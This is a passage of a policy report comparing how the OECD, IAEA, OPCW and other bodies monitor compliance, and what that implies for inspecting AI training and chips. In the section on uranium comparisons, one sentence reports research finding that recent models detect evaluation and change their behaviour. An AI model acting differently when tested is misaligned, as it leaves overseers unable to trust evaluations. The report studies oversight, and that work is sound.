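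The first version asked 39 questions in seven sections. Companies had to explain, for example, how they test for risks, deal with security weaknesses and tell users that content is AI-generated. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 of the 25 reports from 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Participants included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as small consultancies that do not train advanced models. Chinese developers could not take part, because a participant must come from a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

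Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Many questions took the form "does your organisation do this?", which encourages companies to answer yes and add reassurance. Companies described how they attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the biggest developers linked to their own policy documents instead of answering, and they can change those pages later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, but this does not seem to have softened the criticism.

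The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic. Page count is a poor guide to openness, since a short report with test results would be more useful than a long one without them.

OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that the secretariat confirms that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers. The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may remove it from a public list if they turn out not to be. But somebody outside the OECD, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the inaccuracy first.

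The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes reports easier to compare, and includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to use it. By the end of November, about 20 of them appeared in the OECD's list of published reports. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral were among those still missing. Other organisations, including Anthropic, had reported without being among the 55, and the total for 2026 stood at 35.

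Reporting is supposed to be annual, but by the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had gone more than a year without a new report. The OECD may remove organisations from its list for failing to report on time. Removing them now would be a little unfair, because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire for part of that time. It has also moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

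The new questions produce more usable information. Of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September, 26 build or deploy agents, according to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that cover the tools, data and systems an agent can reach as well as the model. A customer choosing a supplier could learn from these answers if the supplier was honest.

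The framework would not reveal the hypothetical training run of 100,000 chips, because a company could describe its general approach to risk and answer every question truthfully without mentioning it. Governments would also have no formal part in reviewing the answers, since the framework has no equivalent of the ILO's conference committee, where someone has to explain in person.

Reporting may still improve companies' behaviour. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. This resembles the learning that Creamer and Simmons describe in governments, but the evidence is mainly what participants and other interested people have told researchers. The selection problem is also at least as bad as it is for torture, because companies that volunteer to describe their safety work are likely to be those already doing some.

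Several improvements would be easy to make. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them and what they found. The OECD could also invite comments from researchers and employees' groups and publish them next to the company's answers, as the ILO and GREVIO do. EU law might also provide some checking. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that 80% of the new questions concern matters that EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those match the rules at least partly. That is about 46% of all the questions. A regulator that can demand evidence on those points could notice if a company told the public something different.

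Rankings would be harder to introduce. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to a proposal for scoring the reports. The companies' objections are reasonable, because a consultancy and a developer of advanced models face very different risks, and a score might reward good writing. But Kelley and Simmons's results suggest that grades put pressure on governments, and companies that compete for customers may be even more sensitive to them.

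### Should a monitor recommend as well as describe?

A monitor that only describes can keep the trust of governments that disagree about policy. Governments give the WTO's secretariat fuller answers because its report does not start a case, and the IPCC can keep both oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas in one process because it does not tell either group what to do. An AI monitor would have similar reasons to be careful about recommending policy. A developer might share the results of a dangerous-capability test with scientists who will summarise them, but refuse if those scientists could call for the model's withdrawal. Experts on machine learning also have no special authority to decide how much risk a country should accept in exchange for better medicines.

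The drawback of a description is that it may leave everyone free to ignore it. Suppose a monitor finds that six of ten developers do not test whether their models can help with biological weapons. A government can welcome this finding and do nothing. If the monitor had recommended that governments require such tests by the end of the year, legislators and journalists could ask in January why their government had not done so. ILO experts and UN committees can follow up an earlier recommendation in the next round, which is much harder to do with an observation. The UN's AI panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it will not be able to follow up its findings in this way.

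Scientists can give governments some guidance through conditional statements. The IPCC has calculated that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would mean cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by about 43% between 2019 and 2030, but it does not tell governments to adopt that limit. An AI panel could similarly write that if governments want to detect a certain capability before release, developers need to run a certain kind of test. Governments would still choose the aim, but they could no longer claim not to know what it required.

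For recommendations to a particular country or company, GREVIO's arrangement seems better than a complete ban. The experts publish their findings without asking permission, then a separate committee of governments turns them into requests with a deadline. This would not satisfy a developer that fears any criticism, and governments on the committee might go easy on their allies. But the public would already have the experts' report and could see which findings the governments left out.

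## How do inspectorates check what states declare?

Inspectorates compare what a government declares with evidence they gather themselves. The IAEA measures nuclear material, counts fuel and films storage ponds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends teams into chemical plants, many of them privately owned. Both have a good chance of exposing a false declaration about a site they visit, but they can do little about a government that keeps them out. Only some of their methods would suit AI. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but that would not show how the chips had been used.

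### What a state tells the IAEA

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) accept safeguards only voluntarily. The IAEA checks selected facilities in those five countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with some kind of safeguards agreement in force that June.

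A government must send the IAEA preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, according to the agency's safeguards glossary. Later it fills in a questionnaire about the facility's layout, equipment and flow of material. Inspectors then compare the design with the actual facility, according to *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a guide from the American non-profit NTI.

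After that, the operator has to account for its material by recording everything that enters or leaves each part of the plant and regularly measuring what is there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds only 514 kg, the other 6 kg is "material unaccounted for". Some of it may be stuck in the pipes, the measurements may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it.

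Inspectors check the records and repeat some of the measurements. This works best where the material comes in separate items they can count, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies. Checking is much harder in a plant that dissolves spent fuel and handles plutonium in liquid form. If such a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's standard.

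Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. Once they have measured a container and sealed it, they can often just check the seal next time. They also take radiation measurements, in case a government has put dummy fuel in a storage pond, and sometimes visit several plants at once, in case one has borrowed material from another until the inspectors leave.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for tiny particles of uranium and plutonium. In January 2023 inspectors used this method to find uranium particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the enrichment process. A sample can therefore reveal a discrepancy with a state's declaration, but it may not establish the cause.

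In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### How much material, and how soon?

No inspectorate can find every missing gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA had to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. A separate timeliness goal sets how soon the IAEA aims to detect the loss of that amount.

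| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

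These numbers are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. The values for enriched uranium have not changed since 1980.

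The timeliness goals are also a compromise. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to convert the material. But a government with everything ready could take highly enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection and have finished components about three weeks before the next monthly visit. Few governments are that prepared, and the prospect of being caught within weeks may be enough to deter the rest, even if inspectors would not always arrive in time to prevent a bomb.

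### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. The material was where Iraq said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

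The IAEA had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but it had no good way to check whether they were complete. It could in principle request a special inspection at other sites, but it had little information to base a request on. In 1991, satellite pictures and other intelligence from member states helped the inspectors decide where to look.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2. It could make some of the changes under existing agreements, but the rest needed new consent from states, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A government that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must report certain exports too, including shipments of more than 30 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite to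 one country within a year.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice. Elsewhere they normally give 24 hours. With these powers, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings the same day. They still could not have searched all of Iraq at will, because access away from declared sites depends on having a question to resolve. The protocol is also voluntary, and the IAEA reported that 137 states had one in force in 2024.

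### Reaching a conclusion about a country

The IAEA combines all this evidence in an assessment of the whole country. Analysts first work out how the state could obtain one significant quantity. For example, it could divert declared spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysts then plan inspections, samples and satellite checks to cover the technically plausible steps, without having to guess whether the government wants a bomb.

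In 2024 the IAEA reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The other 15 had outdated agreements meant for countries with very little nuclear material, which give the IAEA too little access to judge. For 75 states, it reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The broader conclusion requires an Additional Protocol. Without one, the IAEA can normally vouch only for the material that the government has declared.

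A long record of inspections loses value quickly when access ends. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. A year later, the IAEA (2026) said that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the declared material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of it is enriched to 60%, as earlier reports indicated, it contains 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) had reminded Iran that the goal is to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. By the time *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) appeared, the sites had gone 17 months without inspections.

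Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, but inspectors have never seen it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA therefore cannot verify what is in the plant.

### Inspecting the chemical industry

Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but chemists can turn it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use, and sets thresholds for each. A government must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year, and the OPCW can inspect the plant if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. The system also covers many ordinary chemical plants that make more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year, because a government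 could convert some of them to make weapons.

Companies report to their own government, not to the OPCW. Each member state must have a National Authority as its contact point. In India, this work includes continuously collecting data from factories all over the country, according to a document on the legal database Indian Kanoon. If a National Authority collects this data badly, inspectors start with a poor list of sites.

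The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice before inspecting a plant that handles thiodiglycol and 120 hours' notice for less sensitive plants. Inspectors hear a briefing, tour the plant and compare production records with the declaration, and they may take samples. They check whether the declared figures are right and whether the plant is making anything it should not.

Companies worry that inspectors will also learn their trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access". The hosts can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, remove confidential papers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. Inspectors can learn that a sample contains no nerve agent without learning the recipe for a new pesticide. If the hosts hide something relevant, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The convention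 sets out these rules in most detail for inspections of suspected violations, but similar protections apply at ordinary chemical plants.

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year. It planned only 210 inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW urged the secretariat to ensure the return to 241 and praised it for keeping the budget close to zero nominal growth. The OPCW (2025) adopted the two-year budget that November. Its recent budgets have been roughly €80 million a year, and it employs about 500 people.

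The IAEA is several times larger, with about 2,500 staff. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. That is about €57,000 for each of 3,000 field verifications, although the money also pays for laboratories, cameras and analysts. Member states froze the regular budget in cash terms even though the amount of material under safeguards was at a record high.

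### The inspection that nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover declared sites. To check for hidden ones, any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, and the accused government cannot refuse. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, calls this the convention's most significant provision. Under *Article IX*, the government must give inspectors access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons.

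The accused state has few ways to stop the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, so 31 of its 41 members would have to vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, then has up to 108 hours to let it into the site. A guilty government could therefore have five days to remove evidence, although inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time.

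By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years. No request has become public since. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it knows about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim innocence and may demand an inspection of the accuser in return. Governments can also raise their concerns privately first.

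*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites. A request would have been lawful and cheap, but it might not have led to quick access. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated Douma by another route. Its director-general can start an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and its teams can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). The team reached Damascus a week after the attack, but security problems kept it from the first site for another week.

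Supporters of challenge inspections can argue that they deter governments from building secret plants, since a government that builds one always risks a request to inspect it. This is possible but hard to test, and governments have less to fear from the power the longer it goes unused.

### What makes inspection possible

Nuclear and chemical inspectors depend on much the same conditions. AI training meets some of them.

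| Condition | Nuclear material | Chemicals | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Chips and electricity, but not a model's abilities |
| A chokepoint | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Weak, because many ordinary plants could be misused | Advanced chip factories and large data centres |
| An agreed threshold | Significant quantities | Annual tonnages | None that binds states worldwide |
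| Legal access | Safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol | The convention | None for an international inspectorate |
| A national authority | Keeps accounts and reports to the IAEA | Collects declarations and deals with the OPCW | None that reports to an international inspectorate |
| Intelligence from member states | Helped to expose Iraq's programme | Has not led to a challenge inspection | Likely to matter for hidden data centres |

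Governments created several of these conditions by agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, sets the one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol and requires states to have National Authorities. The lack of legal access for AI is therefore a political problem that a treaty could fix, although a treaty could not make a model's abilities as easy to measure as a kilogram of plutonium.

### Is AI enough like uranium?

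Critics of the nuclear comparison are right that material accounting can't detect copying. If a government diverts 25 kg of uranium-235, its inventory is short by that amount, but if somebody copies a model's weights, the original is still there and nothing is missing.

A threshold for AI would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year. After three years, a rule aimed at ninety-day runs on 100,000 chips would miss an equally capable run on 12,500. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have many more sites to inspect, much as the IAEA would if it halved its significant quantity for plutonium.

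Testing the model itself may not solve this. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve the problem. Uranium's enrichment level, by contrast, does not change during an inspection.

The comparison is much stronger for hardware. "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals Hatz reviewed, would have participating states regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stay outside. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate items that a factory can number. If a data centre had 80,000 chips, received 25,000 and scrapped 5,000, it should have 100,000, and inspectors who found 150,000 would not have to consider measurement error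 as an explanation.

But a chip in its declared location may still be used to break the rules. Inspectors who find nuclear fuel in a storage pond know that it is not in a bomb, but finding a chip in its declared rack doesn't show whether it is training a secret model or answering customers' questions. Chip accounting would have exposed the extra 50,000 chips in the earlier example, but not what they were running. An AI inspectorate would need records of how chips are used as well as an inventory, and a way to check that nobody had falsified those records.

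Private ownership is a weaker objection, because the OPCW already inspects private companies. Both the United States and China accept its inspections. This makes it a better precedent than the IAEA, whose most intensive checks fall on countries without nuclear weapons. Managed access might let inspectors confirm how many chips a company has without seeing its code. Managed access would be harder to arrange if inspectors had to examine the training itself, because the evidence could include the company's most valuable secrets.

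In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks this tension could get worse as technology improves. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require them to produce logs. Better analysis of those logs could expose more violations, but it could also reveal more about a rival's capabilities. Each government might then release less information, which would make the other less certain and lead the other's domestic critics to demand more inspections. Daley's argument assumes that the United States and China each want some warning of what the other is doing. Better monitoring will not persuade either country to join an agreement if it expects a lasting advantage from secrecy.

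According to Hatz, Boudreaux and others argue that the Soviet Union rejected an American plan in the 1940s for international control of nuclear technology because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

States may agree only on what is easiest to check. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly cover huge training runs in known data centres but leave out smaller runs and copied models.

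## What happens when a monitor finds a breach?

Usually the monitor reports the breach, and governments decide whether to act. The IAEA can withdraw little except its own technical aid. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that audits how countries supervise their airlines, cannot ground a plane. Any serious consequences come from the UN Security Council, other member states or the regulators of a valuable market, and they often come late. Some governments have responded to findings by barring inspectors.

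The table lists the main responses from mild to severe.

| Response | Case | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Thailand's weak checks on its airlines, early 2015 | ICAO | Thailand did not fix them in time, so ICAO published a warning |
| Published finding | South Korea's secret uranium experiments, 2004 | IAEA | South Korea cooperated |
| Help to comply | Russia's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, 1995 | Donor governments | Production ended in 2000 |
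| Loss of votes | Syria's use of chemical weapons, 2021 | Other members of the OPCW | Little change until Syria's government fell |
| Referral to the Security Council | Iran's hidden nuclear work, 2006 | IAEA Board, then the Council | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Market exclusion | Indonesia's airlines, 2007 | European Union | The last airlines came off the list in 2018 |

The order is only a rough guide to how much each response harms a country. A referral that the Security Council ignores may do less harm than a ban on the country's airlines.

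Monitors also treat similar breaches differently. South Korean scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, without declaring it to the IAEA. The agency's Board of Governors expressed serious concern in November 2004 but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Ten months later it found Iran in non-compliance. Iran had some grounds to complain of a double standard, although South Korea had disclosed its experiments itself and Iran had hidden a far larger programme for 18 years.

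### From inspector to Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes their report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the article uses "shall" for every step, so in theory the process is automatic.

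In practice, the Board has a lot of discretion. It consists of 35 governments, and the Statute neither defines non-compliance nor sets a deadline for reporting it. The Board reported North Korea on the day it found a breach in 1993. It took just over four months to report Iran after its 2005 finding, and almost 15 months after its 2025 finding.

No Board member has a veto. A resolution needs a simple majority of those voting for or against, so Russia and China can vote against a finding and lose, as they have repeatedly done over Iran.

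The IAEA's own penalties are light. The Board can suspend technical aid and ask for the return of equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. In a study of safeguards sanctions, Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat found practically no formal measures beyond those in the Statute. In 2007 the Board cut 22 of Iran's 55 technical aid projects, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

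The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had admitted their past work, so the Board reported them to the Security Council only for information. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait. The Board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and the Council took no action. That leaves North Korea and Iran as the only two cases in which a referral might have led to new penalties.

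### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and, on 12 March, announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

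The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, by 28 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no penalty. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but gave inspectors only partial access. In spring 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel without letting inspectors take measurements that could have shown how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Board then suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later.

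An agreement with the United States in October 1994 worked better than the referral had. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to monitor the freeze, although they could not investigate the country's earlier nuclear activities. The freeze lasted eight years, but North Korea worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere, and the agreement collapsed after the United States confronted it about this in 2002.

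North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras that December and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. On 12 February the Board reported North Korea to the Council a second time, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. It did not impose broad sanctions until five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009 and has not let them back since.

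The inspectors exposed a false declaration within a year. The first test came more than 13 years after the first finding, so the failure was not due to a lack of warning.

### Iran, 2005 to 2026

Iran's case has gone through more stages. In the votes below, the figures are for, against and abstaining.

| Date | Step | Vote | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance but delays its report | 22–1–12 | Iran goes on applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access |
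| 4 February 2006 | Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | Iran stops applying the protocol; ordinary inspections continue |
| 16 January 2016 | Nuclear deal takes effect and UN sanctions end | None | Iran applies the protocol again and accepts extra monitoring |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stops carrying out the deal's nuclear commitments | None | Wider access ends; ordinary inspections continue |
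| 12 June 2025 | Board finds non-compliance again | 19–3–11 | Bombing starts the next day and inspections stop; by the end of June the IAEA decides to withdraw all its inspectors |
| 26 September 2025 | Council rejects a delay to the return of sanctions | 4–9–2 | Visits to some undamaged sites only |
| 20 November 2025 | Board demands full cooperation | 19–3–12 | Iran cancels an agreement on resuming inspections |
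| 10 June 2026 | Board repeats its finding | 21–3–10 | No access to any facility in the next reporting period |
| 9 September 2026 | Board reports Iran to the Council | 23–3–8 | The Bushehr power plant only |

The Council's first response to Iran was much stronger than its response to North Korea. In 2006 it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and when Iran refused, it imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010. Iran meanwhile went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. But the sanctions, together with harsher American and European ones, gave Iran a reason to bargain. Under the 2015 deal, it gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted some of the closest monitoring in the IAEA's history. It kept to the main limits until 2019, the year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions.

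The June 2025 finding concerned older matters. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), lists three undeclared sites and accuses Iran of cleaning up locations and giving inspectors explanations that were not credible. Within hours, Iran announced plans for a new enrichment plant, according to UN Geneva (2025). Israel attacked the next day. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the IAEA reported that by September inspectors had returned only to Bushehr.

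UN sanctions returned that autumn through an unusual procedure in the Council resolution behind the 2015 deal. Any country still party to the deal could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August. On 19 September, a proposal to continue sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed, as Mishra (2025) reported for UN News. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September.

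Russia and Iran rejected this as invalid. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Most Western governments consider the sanctions restored, but Iran can still seek trade with a permanent member that does not recognise them.

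The Board waited much longer to make its own report. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the September 2026 resolution said the Board had put off its legal duty at meeting after meeting to give Iran time to change course. Waiting was a reasonable risk at first, because a referral would have been hard to take back. But by the summer of 2026, Iran had given inspectors nothing in return.

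The referral has changed little so far. The Council met on 27 October, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. According to Murphy, Grossi told the Board in November that the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% remains at one site, but cannot verify this.

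Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Bomb damage doesn't explain why Iran also closed undamaged sites. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, reports that inspectors could visit several of these until late 2025. Iran made a better argument in November 2026, when it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A second war had begun that February, and an attacker could use an accurate account of where the uranium is to choose targets.

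Iran dropped the Additional Protocol in direct response to the 2006 referral, but the table does not prove that every finding reduces inspectors' access. The June 2025 resolution and the bombing came a day apart, so nobody can separate their effects. The agreement that Iran cancelled in November 2025 already had little practical value because Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). Iran has considered leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty but, unlike North Korea, has stayed in it.

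### Syria loses its vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but the attacks continued. In April 2020 investigators from the OPCW concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made them, but Syria did not do so.

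On 21 April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast, and it got 85%. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member and still had all its duties, including admitting inspectors. Keeping Syria as a member was sensible, because expelling it would have freed it from the inspections.

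The suspension did not get Syria to make an honest declaration. Syria refused a visa to a senior OPCW expert, which held up talks about gaps in its declaration for well over a year. In November 2023 the members went further and recommended limits on exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW back, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in spring 2025.

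Losing its vote in The Hague probably mattered very little to a government fighting for survival, but the suspension still had some use. It put 87 governments on record as accepting the investigators' findings. The members also set specific steps Syria had to take to regain its rights, so Assad's successors knew what they had to do.

### Help first, or lose the market

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, has a procedure for breaches designed for states that may need help. A government that expects to miss a target can report itself, and the secretariat or another government can also raise the case. A committee of ten governments then looks for the cause and negotiates a plan with deadlines. The members as a whole can offer money and technical advice, issue a caution or, as a last resort, suspend the state's rights under the treaty, including rights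 to trade in the chemicals.

In 1995 Russia warned that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and sprays, by the 1996 deadline. Its economy had collapsed, and its factories had no money to convert. The other members agreed to support funding for Russia if it reported its progress. They also restricted its CFC exports, over its objections. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late, mainly because donors paid for factories to convert or close.

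Aviation relies much more on exclusion. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether governments supervise their airlines properly. If auditors find a serious danger, they tell the government privately, then publish a warning if it doesn't act in time. ICAO goes no further, but other countries can. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, they have to recognise a country's safety certificates only if those certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards, so they have a legal reason to keep out airlines from countries with weak regulators.

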